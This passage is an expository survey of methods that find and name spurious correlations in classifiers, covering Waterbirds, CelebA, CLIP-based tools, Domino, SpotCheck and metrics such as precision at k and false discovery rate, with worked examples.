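# Text-guided discovery of spurious correlations, tested on planted shortcuts

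## Shortcuts, slices and discovery through language

Text-guided discovery of spurious correlations is a group of methods that find which irrelevant features of its input a trained model depends on and describe them in words. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which learn from labelled photographs how to label new ones. If a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass under them, the method should output something like "grass". Nobody has a complete list of such dependences for any real model, so researchers build one in on purpose and check whether the method reports it.

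### The Waterbirds dataset

The Waterbirds dataset recurs as a test case throughout this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The rest appear on the other background, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

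A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images mixed in the same proportions, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error, showed the same pattern less strongly. Their accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

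Average accuracy hides the failure because the small groups contain so few images. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy. The test set gives each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds so that accuracy on the rare combinations can be measured. The average then weights each group by its share of the training images.

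Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in two datasets that already contained spurious correlations. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are unusually common in its contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences.

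| Dataset | Label | Misleading feature | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | follows, contradicts or neither | negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs that contain a negation although the second sentence follows | 82.5% | 65.7% |

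The gap is easy to reproduce, but its size varies. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ordinary training gave 98.1% average accuracy and 70.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 95.3% and 44.9% on CelebA. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) identifies three species in Waterbirds that are labeled "waterbird" but should be labeled "landbird", so some predictions counted as errors on this dataset may be correct.

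### A correlation in the data and a shortcut in the model

A *cue* is any feature of an input that may go together with a label, such as a water background, a logo or the word "never". A *spurious correlation* is an association in the data between a cue and a label that is not part of the intended task. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses to make its predictions, and a *planted shortcut* is one that experimenters built in deliberately. A *slice* is a group of examples that share an attribute a person can recognise, such as photographs of vintage cars. The most important slice here is the *conflicting group*, where the cue points to the wrong label. In Waterbirds, this group consists of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

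People often confuse shortcuts with the opportunities for them in a dataset, but the difference determines what a discovery tool has to show. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treat a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They distinguish this rule from the "shortcut opportunities" that a dataset offers.

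In their toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear top right or bottom left, and the moons top left or bottom right. The network can tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A standard fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. Whether a correlation becomes a shortcut therefore depends on the model.

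Real networks trained on the same Waterbirds images can be misled by the background to very different degrees. Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% when they stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, and 60.0% when they trained to convergence. When they again stopped after one pass but minimised the error of the worst group instead of the average, it was 86.0%. Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 98%. A tool that only inspected the dataset would report "background" for all three models and miss these differences.

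Low accuracy on the conflicting group suggests a shortcut but does not prove one, because the group may be small, its images may be hard, or its labels may be wrong. Proof requires showing *reliance*, the causal dependence of the prediction on the cue, which is measured by changing the cue and observing the output. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add the cue to images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the cue's class, then record the share of predictions that switch to that class.

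### How phrases and pictures come to share a space

To name a shortcut, a program needs a way to relate words to images. Many of these tools use an existing *joint image-text embedding*, a vector space in which images and phrases with similar meanings lie close together. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

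CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector, which the program scales to length one. Training then repeats a few steps:

1. Take a batch of N images together with the N texts that accompanied them.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every text. For vectors of length one this is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
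3. Of these N × N numbers, N belong to true pairs and N² − N to false ones. Adjust both encoders so that the first rise and the second fall.

The loss function measures how well the model picks out which of the N texts in a batch came with each image, and which of the N images came with each text, and averages the two losses. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every batch held more than a billion false pairings. OpenAI's *CLIP*, written for a general audience, explains that a model can only do well at this task if it learns to recognise a wide range of visual concepts and associate them with their names. The trained model can then sort photographs without further training. To separate dogs from cats, one embeds "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and checks which phrase's embedding is closer to the picture's.

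Discovery tools need to compare a phrase with a whole set of pictures. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, simply average. Write v(x) for the vector of image x, t(a) for the vector of phrase a, and |D| for the number of images in the set D:

sim(a, D) = (1/|D|) × the sum of v(x) · t(a) over all images x in D

Because the dot product is linear, averaging a phrase's similarity to each image in a set gives the same result as taking its similarity to the average image vector. Representing the set by a single vector is convenient but loses information. If half of the images a model gets wrong show beaches and half show office interiors, the average may not be close to either description.

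Taken alone, the number means little. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, measured how far apart matching images and captions lie in CLIP's space and got an average distance of 1.18. For vectors of length one that works out to a cosine of only about 0.3. Images cluster in one region and texts in another, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. Fortunately the gap is roughly the same vector for every pair, so it largely cancels when one phrase meets two sets of images. Take the waterbird photographs that a classifier got wrong and those that it got right, and compute

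sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, right).

"Bird" fits both sets equally well, so it scores near zero, while "forest" fits the wrong set better and gets a clearly positive score, as Kim and colleagues observed.

Any tool that works this way inherits the weaknesses of the embedding. CLIP is poor at counting objects and at fine distinctions, such as telling apart car models or flower species, and OpenAI warns that CLIP's answers can depend on how the phrase is worded. Checking the results with a second embedding helps less than one might hope, because it may not be independent of the first. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists ALIGN, BASIC and OpenCLIP among the models that followed CLIP, and notes that OpenAI's CLIP models filtered the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, the data used to train OpenCLIP.

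### What the tools describe

Some tools describe groups of errors in words, some describe differences between captions, and others describe internal features of the model.

Tools that describe groups of errors grew out of *slice discovery*, the automatic search for subsets of data on which a model performs badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Some have based their predictions on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, and such models often fail on patients who do not have a drain yet. A missed diagnosis is most dangerous for these patients, and hospital data seldom record who has a drain. Domino first groups the errors, then describes each group with a phrase from a prepared list, its *candidate vocabulary*.

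Bias-to-Text, a method by Kim and colleagues, uses a captioning program to describe the misclassified images of a class, then extracts the words that recur often. It needs no prepared list of candidate shortcuts, but it can only find what appears in the captions.

The third approach examines the model's internals. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, which writes a short description, or *concept label*, for a single neuron. MILAN works from the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly, as *CoSy* (2024) explains. Such a label can be produced even if the model makes no mistakes, but it does not show whether the neuron affects the prediction.

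Error-based tools can confuse newcomers because the words they output describe the images on which a shortcut fails. For blond hair in CelebA, Bias-to-Text outputs "man", although the model's shortcut is to predict "blond" from *female* appearance. The reader has to infer the cue from the opposite of the output word.

### Why words, and why a known answer

The older way to look for shortcuts is with a heat map, which marks the pixels that most influenced a prediction. It gives a location in one picture. If it highlights a patch of bamboo behind a gull, the cue could be bamboo, the colour green, or vertical stripes. The user has to guess which, then check many more pictures. Eyuboglu and colleagues call this kind of inspection slow and prone to confirmation bias.

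Adebayo and colleagues tested the practice on models that verifiably relied on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They also asked about 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Each person saw one of three types of explanation, including heat maps, or none. None of the explanations effectively helped participants who had not heard about the possible cues. In a separate comparison, the heat-map methods sometimes pointed to a cue in models that did not use it. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may work after all. Even when a heat map works, the user still has to name the cue.

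A cluster of misclassified images with no description has the same drawback. Earlier slice discovery methods generally left users to work out what the examples had in common, as Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out, and often they shared nothing that an expert would recognise. Given a phrase such as "bamboo", an engineer can collect images of waterbirds in front of bamboo, count the errors, and add such images to the training data if there are too many. This test can also show that the phrase is wrong, which is harder to do for a highlighted region in a heatmap.

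A plausible phrase can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and got the word "flower" for ants that a classifier had mistaken for bees. The word is plausible and quite possibly true, but nobody has a full list of ImageNet shortcuts to check it against or to show how many others the tool missed. Stanford AI Lab argues that, for slice discovery in general, a method's failure rate is very hard to estimate when the full set of a model's weak spots is unknown. With Waterbirds, the experimenters chose the background themselves, so anyone can mark "forest" right and "species" wrong.

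## What makes a planted shortcut a known answer

Even when experimenters have chosen the cue themselves, as in Waterbirds, a particular network may ignore it, or may have some other weakness that a tool reports instead. A planted shortcut can serve as the known answer in a test only if three conditions hold:

1. A person can recognise the cue and put it into words.
2. The model has learned to use it.
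3. The experimenters know the model's other weaknesses or have ruled them out.

If nobody can put the planted cue into words, no phrase counts as a correct answer. If the model ignores the cue, a tool should not report it. If the model has unlisted weaknesses, a phrase other than the planted one may be a mistake or a real discovery.

The second condition has to be checked separately for each model. In MultiNLI, the odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it contains "never". In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested ten such surface features by having a language model remove each one without changing the pair's correct label, then measuring whether the classifier became less confident in the label associated with that feature. BERT, a widely used text model, depended on nine of the ten features, while RoBERTa, a closely related model that they trained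 on the same pairs, depended on six.

Other weaknesses are hard to rule out because a group of errors does not show what caused it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that the errors in a slice may come from one shortcut, from several, or from images that lack the evidence the task requires.

### Choosing which examples the model sees

The least intrusive way to plant a cue is to leave every image as it is and select the ones that go into the training set. Take 1,000 images in two equal classes, with the cue in 90% of one class and 10% of the other:

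| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (500 images) | 450 | 50 |
| Class B (500 images) | 50 | 450 |

The correlation between label and cue is the share of images that have both, minus the share one would expect by chance, divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

r = (0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8

The conflicting group has 100 images, 50 in class A without the cue and 50 in class B with it. In a balanced set like this one, the conflicting share is (1 − r)/2, so a correlation r of 0.2 leaves 400 conflicting images out of 1,000. The 95% match in Waterbirds would correspond to a correlation of 0.9 if its classes were equal in size, and would leave 50 out of 1,000.

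Eyuboglu and colleagues run this calculation backwards to build the benchmark for Domino. They fix the correlation α, the size n of the dataset and the frequencies of label and cue, then solve for the number of images that need both:

n(both) = α(n − 1) × s(label) × s(cue) + n(label) × n(cue) / n

For the example above, this gives 0.8 × 999 × 0.25 + 250, or about 450 images. The paper's appendix prints the variance, μ(1 − μ), where the formula needs the standard deviation. Rebuilding the benchmark with the printed formula would give 300 images and a correlation of only 0.2.

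Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, go through one case from start to finish. They drew 30,000 photographs from CelebA so that neckties and eyeglasses correlated at 0.8, and trained a model to detect neckties. Among people without a necktie, the model was right 99.1% of the time overall but only 51.9% of the time when the person wore glasses. (The code printed alongside counts the errors in that group, not the correct answers, so the second figure may really be 48.1%. The gap is enormous in either case.)

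Resampling does well on the first condition, because the cue comes from human annotations and already has a name. It does less well on the other two. Selecting photographs for glasses may also select for age or sex, and the model could be using one of those. An accuracy gap cannot distinguish these cues from glasses, but editing the glasses out of the same photographs could.

An experiment on sound shows how much it matters to check whether a model learned the planted shortcut. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, paired five target sounds with sounds that naturally accompany them, such as applause with laughter. In the planted version of the data, every applause clip contained laughter and no other clip did, so the correlation was perfect. They also trained a control model for each pair on clips without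 the companion sound, then tested both models on clips with and without it. Each score below is the average of recall on the target sound and recall on all other sounds combined.

| Target and cue | Planted model, cue present | Planted model, cue absent | Control model, cue present | Control model, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
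| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

Four of the planted models did significantly worse without the cue, but the dog model did not, even though a clock accompanied every dog in its training data. Bolaños and colleagues therefore stopped counting the clock as a right answer and used the pair as a negative control, a case in which a tool should not report the cue. With only 50 test clips per class, they could have missed a weak dependence on clocks.

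The control models are needed because the clips with and without the cue are different recordings, and one set may be easier. The bird model scored about 18 points lower on clips without wind, but a control model that had never trained on windy bird clips also scored 8 points lower on the windless ones. Perhaps half of the apparent shortcut is therefore a difference in difficulty. For liquid and female speech, the control model scored the same on both sets, so the 27-point drop is much better evidence of a shortcut.

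These recordings also contained unplanned cues. The researchers examined 30 applause clips and found that 21 had crowd-related annotations. Their tool reported "crowd noise" for the control model, which they count as the discovery of an unexpected shortcut. It may be one, but they did not test crowd noise separately from the applause it accompanies.

### The 1,235 settings of the Domino benchmark

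Eyuboglu and colleagues resampled on a much larger scale. Each setting in their benchmark consists of a dataset, a model trained on it, and annotations that mark the group on which the model fails. They drew the data from CelebA, ImageNet, a collection of chest X-rays and a set of EEG recordings, and created three kinds of weakness:

| Weakness | How they created it | Trained models | Simulated models |
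|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | label and cue correlate at 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 | 882 |
| Rare group | a subclass makes up 1% to 10% of its class | 202 | 262 |
| Noisy labels | 1% to 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong | 327 | 459 |

Each of the 1,235 settings is a trained model. Only 706 of them contain a planted correlation, so an average over the whole benchmark also reflects how well a tool finds rare subclasses and bad labels.

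Eyuboglu and colleagues checked that a model had picked up the weakness by requiring its accuracy on the marked group to be at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. This excludes models that ignored the cue, but the threshold is low. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary images and 84% on the conflicting group would pass, and a tool would have few errors to work with.

A trained model may also fail on groups that nobody marked, and a tool that correctly reports one of these groups still scores zero. Eyuboglu and colleagues dealt with this by adding simulated models. A simulated model draws each prediction at random from a probability distribution that depends only on the true label and on whether the image belongs to the marked group. For natural images, they set the rate of correct predictions to 40% inside the group and 75% outside it. The errors outside the group are random, so they are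 unlikely to form a second group with something in common.

In the example of 1,000 images, these rates produce about 60 errors in the conflicting group and 225 elsewhere, so a tool has to find a cluster that holds about a fifth of all the errors.

Simulating a model's errors gives excellent control over its other weaknesses, but the simulation contains no actual shortcut. No network depends on glasses, and the wrong answers are only arranged as if one did. These answers are enough to test whether a tool can group errors and describe the group, but they cannot test a tool that examines neurons, because a simulated model has none.

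### Adding something to the image

Experimenters can also add a cue that was not in the original data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The experimenters pasted a patch onto some of the dog images in the training set. The versions shown include ones with the patch on 0%, 5%, 85% and 95% of those images. They then tested each model on dogs without the patch and ships with it. Accuracy on both fell as the share of patched dogs grew, so the models were missing dogs that lacked the patch and mistaking patched ships for dogs. The model trained without patches serves as a control.

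Comparing the model's predictions for the same ship with and without the patch is a better check than measuring an accuracy gap between groups of existing photographs. Only the patch differs, so a change in the prediction directly shows that the model relies on it.

The choice of test images affects which tools can find a planted shortcut. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray in one age group and left the test set clean. The model's errors then fall on X-rays without the cue, so a tool that describes misclassified test images cannot find it. Wang and colleagues could find it because their method traces errors back to the training images behind them.

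A trigger is a pattern that experimenters add to images from other classes, and they relabel those images as the target class. The model learns to output the target class whenever the pattern appears, which is easy to verify by adding the pattern to clean images. Whether a person could name the pattern depends on its design. Inserting a patch or trigger into ordinary photographs does not remove the weaknesses the model would have had anyway.

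### SpotCheck and the mislabelled subset

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues drew their own images to get a complete list of a model's weaknesses (*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, 2022). Their benchmark, SpotCheck, contains simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text in two sizes, two colours and two textures. The model must decide whether a picture contains a square. In each dataset, six to eight features vary and the rest stay fixed.

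The researchers then chose one to three "blindspots" for each model, their word for slices on which the model fails. Each blindspot is defined by a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a speckled background, a striped square of a certain colour and some text. The researchers gave every training image in a blindspot the wrong label and kept the test labels correct. Most features have two equally likely values, so a blindspot defined by five features covers about one image in 32, and one defined by seven covers about one in 128.

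Plumb and colleagues confirmed that their networks reached about 99% accuracy outside the blindspots and close to zero inside. An average of 99% could still hide another failing group as small as one in 128. Researchers can check every combination of features when they have a full list of them, but they can't do this with photographs.

Plumb and colleagues also had to make sure the answer was unique. Suppose that shapes are blue or orange and plain or striped, and that a model fails on everything orange or striped. One could describe its blindspots as "orange" and "blue and striped", or as "striped" and "orange and plain". If the answer key held one pair and a tool returned the other, the tool would score zero despite describing the failures exactly. They therefore required any two blindspots of a model to differ in the values of at least two features.

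Flipping every label in a group made the networks learn all the intended blindspots every time, but it is a crude intervention, so the researchers also tried gentler ones on 50 other configurations. With half of the labels flipped at random, the networks learned all the intended blindspots in 36 cases. With 30% flipped, they did so in 5. Removing the group from the training data had no effect in any of the 50, because the networks could handle combinations they had never seen.

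Mislabelling training examples did not reliably plant blindspots in photographs. The researchers built a second benchmark from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes annotated with the objects in them. The task was to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and the mislabelled groups were either broad ("zebras") or specific ("elephants with people"). They counted a blindspot as learned if the network's detection rate for the target objects was at least 20 percentage points lower inside the group than outside it. Networks learned all their intended blindspots in only 65 of 90 configurations: 26 of 30 with one blindspot, 20 of 30 with two and 19 of 30 with three. A likely reason is that a network can memorise individual mislabelled photographs without learning what they have in common, and so still classify new photographs of elephants with people correctly.

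Discarding the other 25 was necessary, because a tool cannot find a weakness that does not exist, but it skewed the sample. Among the blindspots that the networks did learn, 54% were specific in models with one blindspot and only 40% in models with three. The number of blindspots was therefore correlated with their specificity, and the remaining sample favoured tools that are good at finding broad groups. To separate the two factors, Plumb and colleagues built further sets of models in which they held one of them constant. They also did not compute false alarms on COCO, since these networks surely had weaknesses that nobody had planted.

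### Is a mislabelled subset a shortcut?

A network that answers "no square" whenever a square appears with a circle is arguably using a shortcut, because its answer depends on the circle, which is irrelevant to the task. Adding a circle to a picture of a square would change the prediction, which is the usual test of reliance. With such a simple rule, the circle also correlates with the training label, since half of the pictures without a circle are labeled "square" and none of the pictures with a circle are.

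A shortcut makes the network's task easier. A classifier that relies on water can ignore the bird and still be right most of the time on new data of the same kind. The SpotCheck network has to find the square and also learn an exception to the rule. It learned this slightly different task from bad labels, and the exception makes it give wrong answers on correctly labelled data. The exception therefore doesn't meet Geirhos and colleagues' definition, which requires a shortcut to do well on standard benchmarks. Also, when five or more features define the exception, none of them alone is very informative about the label.

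Wang and colleagues' criterion, that the errors in a group should be "wrong for the same reason", covers both. A mislabelled subset meets it because its errors all come from the same corrupted labels. SpotCheck is therefore a sound test of whether a tool can separate and recover groups of errors with a common cause. It is a weaker test of whether the tool can identify a shortcut, because a description of the errors, such as "elephants with people", is already the answer. Nobody has to infer a cue from the output, as they do with "man" in CelebA's blond-hair classification.

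### The objection that planted cues are unnatural

Planted cues tend to be stronger and cleaner than natural ones, and there are usually fewer of them per model. A tool could therefore do well on every benchmark described so far and still miss the shortcuts in a real hospital system. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite a study of hip-fracture detectors whose performance depended on age, sex, scanner, department and several other attributes. When the researchers balanced the test data for these, performance fell almost to chance. A benchmark with one cue per model doesn't reproduce this dependence on many attributes at once.

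Eyuboglu and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8, and they report that weak slices are particularly hard to find. They also modelled their three kinds of weakness on a survey of documented failures, such as melanoma detectors that respond to the ink dermatologists use to mark suspicious moles. The survey supports their choice of kinds but doesn't measure how strong such correlations usually are, so nobody can say whether a typical natural shortcut would fall between 0.2 and 0.8, or where in that range it would be.

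Plumb and colleagues call it an open question whether blindspots induced with wrong labels behave like those that arise on their own, and they warn against reading SpotCheck's discovery rates as estimates for realistic images. They defend the benchmark as a way to learn what makes discovery harder. Tools recovered a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had more of them, and most tools did worse when the blindspots were more specific. Both patterns reappeared on COCO. They also criticize earlier benchmarks, including Domino's, for planting only one blindspot per model, which may make the results too optimistic.

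The natural pairs of Bolaños and colleagues address only part of the objection. Laughter accompanies applause in real recordings, but not in every clip.

A tool built on an image-text embedding may do better on natural cues than on planted ones, since it may find a zebra easier to recognise than a striped square. Its score on planted cues is therefore not an upper limit. Domino found fewer blindspots than a rival method, Spotlight, among SpotCheck's drawn shapes, but more among the photographs of COCO. Plumb and colleagues attributed part of this reversal to Domino's use of CLIP, which they suspect is better suited to photographs because it was trained on similar images.

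## What counts as finding a shortcut, and what counts as a false alarm

Papers on shortcut discovery often report three results as one: finding the right examples, naming them correctly, and showing that the model uses the named cue. A tool can achieve any one of these without the others. For example, it can group photographs of dogs on sofas but label them "indoors", or it can output "sofa" for a model whose predictions don't depend on sofas.

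Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino accurately identifies 36% of the 1,235 slices in their benchmark and generates the exact name in 35% of settings. These similar percentages don't mean that Domino named nearly everything it found. The 36% refers to identifying groups of examples across photographs, X-rays and EEG recordings, while the researchers measured naming only on photographs. Neither figure is the share of settings in which Domino did both, and neither required testing whether the model used the cue.

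### Precision at k

To score the grouping, Eyuboglu and colleagues take the k images that a tool places most firmly in a group and count how many belong to the planted slice:

precision at k = (number of the top k images that are in the planted slice) / k

Precision at k is the fraction of a group's top k examples that belong to a planted slice, with k set to 10. A tool returns several groups, so each planted slice gets the score of the group that matches it best. Under the formal definition, the tool succeeds if this precision exceeds a threshold β for every planted slice, so success rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same β.

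Scoring a tool only on its best group favors tools that return many groups, because wrong groups don't lower the score. If a planted slice makes up a tenth of the images, a random group of ten will contain one member of the slice on average, for a precision of 0.1. A tool that returns five such random groups and is scored on the best one will average about 0.22.

It is also hard to tell from ten images how much of the slice a tool has found. Plumb and colleagues point to an example in the Domino paper where the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but the returned images showed men wearing glasses. Each image counts as correct, but a user might conclude that the model has a gender bias.

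A simple grouping method can reach high precision. One baseline in the Domino paper only groups images by their true label and the model's prediction, and it beat Domino's grouping step on photographs with planted correlations. If a model fails mainly on the conflicting group, most of the images it gets wrong are already the ones the method is meant to find.

The error rate inside a reported group is an even worse measure, because these tools are designed to find errors. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A tool that returned only the other 10% would make the model seem to fail on all such photographs.

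### The rank of the correct name

Domino ranks about 10,000 candidate phrases for each group of photographs by how well they fit. It is natural to score naming by the correct name's position in this list and, over many settings, by how often that name is among the first k phrases. For planted correlations, the correct name came first in 41.0% of settings and was among the first ten in 55.4%. If we use the more generous top-ten figure, we assume that a user can pick the right phrase out of ten.

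Eyuboglu and colleagues accept the exact name of the slice or a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it rejects some useful answers. It also requires one name per slice, and when the slice comes from a correlation, one name may not describe all of it. If neckties go with glasses in the training data, the conflicting group contains people with glasses but no necktie and people with a necktie but no glasses, so "glasses" describes only half of them. Researchers must decide before the test whether to accept the cue, its absence, or both.

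### The four SpotCheck measures

SpotCheck's measures take the size of each group into account. Write G for a group of images that a tool reports and B for a true blindspot. The *blindspot precision* is the share of the reported group that lies inside the blindspot:

BP(G, B) = |G ∩ B| / |G|

If this share is at least 0.8, Plumb and colleagues say that G belongs to B. They chose a high fixed threshold because a user has to look at the images and work out what they have in common. A rule such as "better than chance" would accept groups that are mostly noise. They cite an earlier method whose groups on Waterbirds and CelebA sometimes contained only one relevant image in seven.

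The *blindspot recall* is the share of the blindspot that the tool has found. It pools all the reported groups that belong to the blindspot:

BR(B) = |(union of all G that belong to B) ∩ B| / |B|

Pooling makes sense because a user who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can combine them into "zebras". A blindspot counts as covered if its recall reaches 0.8. The last two measures describe the whole output:

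discovery rate = (number of blindspots covered) / (number of true blindspots)

false discovery rate = (number of reported groups that belong to no blindspot) / (number of reported groups)

The researchers lowered both thresholds to 0.5 for photographs from COCO, where discovery is harder. Discovery rates from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

These formulas compare sets of images, so they measure how well a tool groups images, not how well it names what they share. To apply the formulas to a phrase, an evaluator has to either decide which images the phrase describes or use the group of images that the tool attached to it.

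### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts dogs from cats, with two planted shortcuts: sofas go with cats and snow goes with dogs. The test set contains 100 dogs on sofas and 100 cats in snow, and the model fails on both groups. A tool returns ten descriptions ranked by importance, each with its own set of images, and the sets don't overlap.

| Place in list | Description | Images | Dogs on sofas | Cats in snow | Best precision |
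|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "sofa" | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | "couch" | 30 | 27 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | "blurry photo" | 25 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | "cushion" | 20 | 16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 7 | "white wall" | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | five others | | | | below 0.80 |

Three descriptions match the sofa shortcut. Together they contain 45 + 27 + 16 = 88 of the 100 dogs on sofas, so the recall is 0.88 and the tool has covered this blindspot. No single group would have been enough, since the largest, "sofa", reaches only 0.45. For the snow shortcut, no group passes the precision threshold, so the recall is zero. The tool has found one of the two shortcuts, which gives a discovery rate of 1/2. Counting matching descriptions instead of shortcuts would credit the tool with three successes, although an engineer reading the list would learn only about sofas.

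Seven of the ten groups belong to neither blindspot, so the false discovery rate is 0.7. The rate under SpotCheck would be lower, because Plumb and colleagues deliberately let the tools return more groups than necessary and so count false discoveries only among the top groups needed to reach the discovery rate. Here the first four groups are enough, and only "blurry photo" is a false discovery, so the rate is 1/4.

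The same output scores higher on precision at 10. Suppose the top ten images under "sofa" are all dogs on sofas, and six of the top ten under "white wall" are cats in snow. The two shortcuts score 1.0 and 0.6, an average of 0.8. If "snow" was the tool's fourth choice for the "white wall" group, its first choice was correct for one of the two shortcuts, and its first ten choices included the correct name for both. A paper could accurately report 50%, 80% or 100% for this tool, depending on the measure.

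### Why false alarms are hard to count

A false alarm is a reported shortcut that the model does not use. In the example, "blurry photo" matches neither planted shortcut, but the classifier may still do badly on blurry photographs. Showing that the report is false requires a complete list of the model's true weaknesses, which is available for SpotCheck's drawn shapes but not for photographs.

Plumb and colleagues got the following results for four tools on 100 SpotCheck models. PlaneSpot is their own tool.

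| Tool | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The false discovery rates are probably too low. If a tool covered none of a model's blindspots, there was no obvious number of top items to score, so the researchers left that model out of the average. If the dog and cat example included a second model for which all ten of the tool's reports were wrong, the average discovery rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, but the average false discovery rate would remain 0.25. Counting all ten reports as false would raise it to about 0.63.

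This affects weak tools most. Barlow missed more than half of the blindspots, so it probably had more models excluded than PlaneSpot did. Its rate of 0.03 therefore doesn't mean that 97% of everything it reported was right.

The measure can also be too harsh. If half of a group's images come from one blindspot and half from another, its best precision is 0.5, so it counts as a false discovery. Such a group is confusing, but it isn't a false alarm, because every image in it shows a planted failure.

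Statisticians use "false discovery rate" differently, to mean the expected share of chance findings among the associations they accept. Ravuru and Srivastava test many pairs of text feature and label, and apply a standard correction to limit this rate. The correction addresses associations in the data, not whether the model uses them. If they had relied on the statistics alone, up to four of their ten reports could have been false alarms for RoBERTa, even if all ten associations were real.

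### Using a control model

A control model makes it possible to count some false alarms without a complete list. Researchers run the tool on planted models and on control models, and compare how often it reports the cue:

net detection = (share of planted models for which the tool reports the cue) − (share of control models for which it does)

A tool that outputs "watermark" for every model would detect all planted watermarks but have a net detection of zero. Readers could not spot this problem from discovery rates alone.

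The comparison covers only reports of the planted cue. If the tool outputs "blurry photo" for both kinds of model, both may be sensitive to blur, or the tool may tend to output that phrase regardless of the model. The researchers also have to check that the control models ignore the cue. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if adding the cue changed the prediction in more than 85% of cases, and "normal" if it did so in fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

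### What Adebayo and colleagues found

Adebayo and colleagues used these pairs of models to ask whether explanation methods can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The models' main task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers planted the tag, the stripes or the blur in images from the pre-puberty class. They repeated the test with knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

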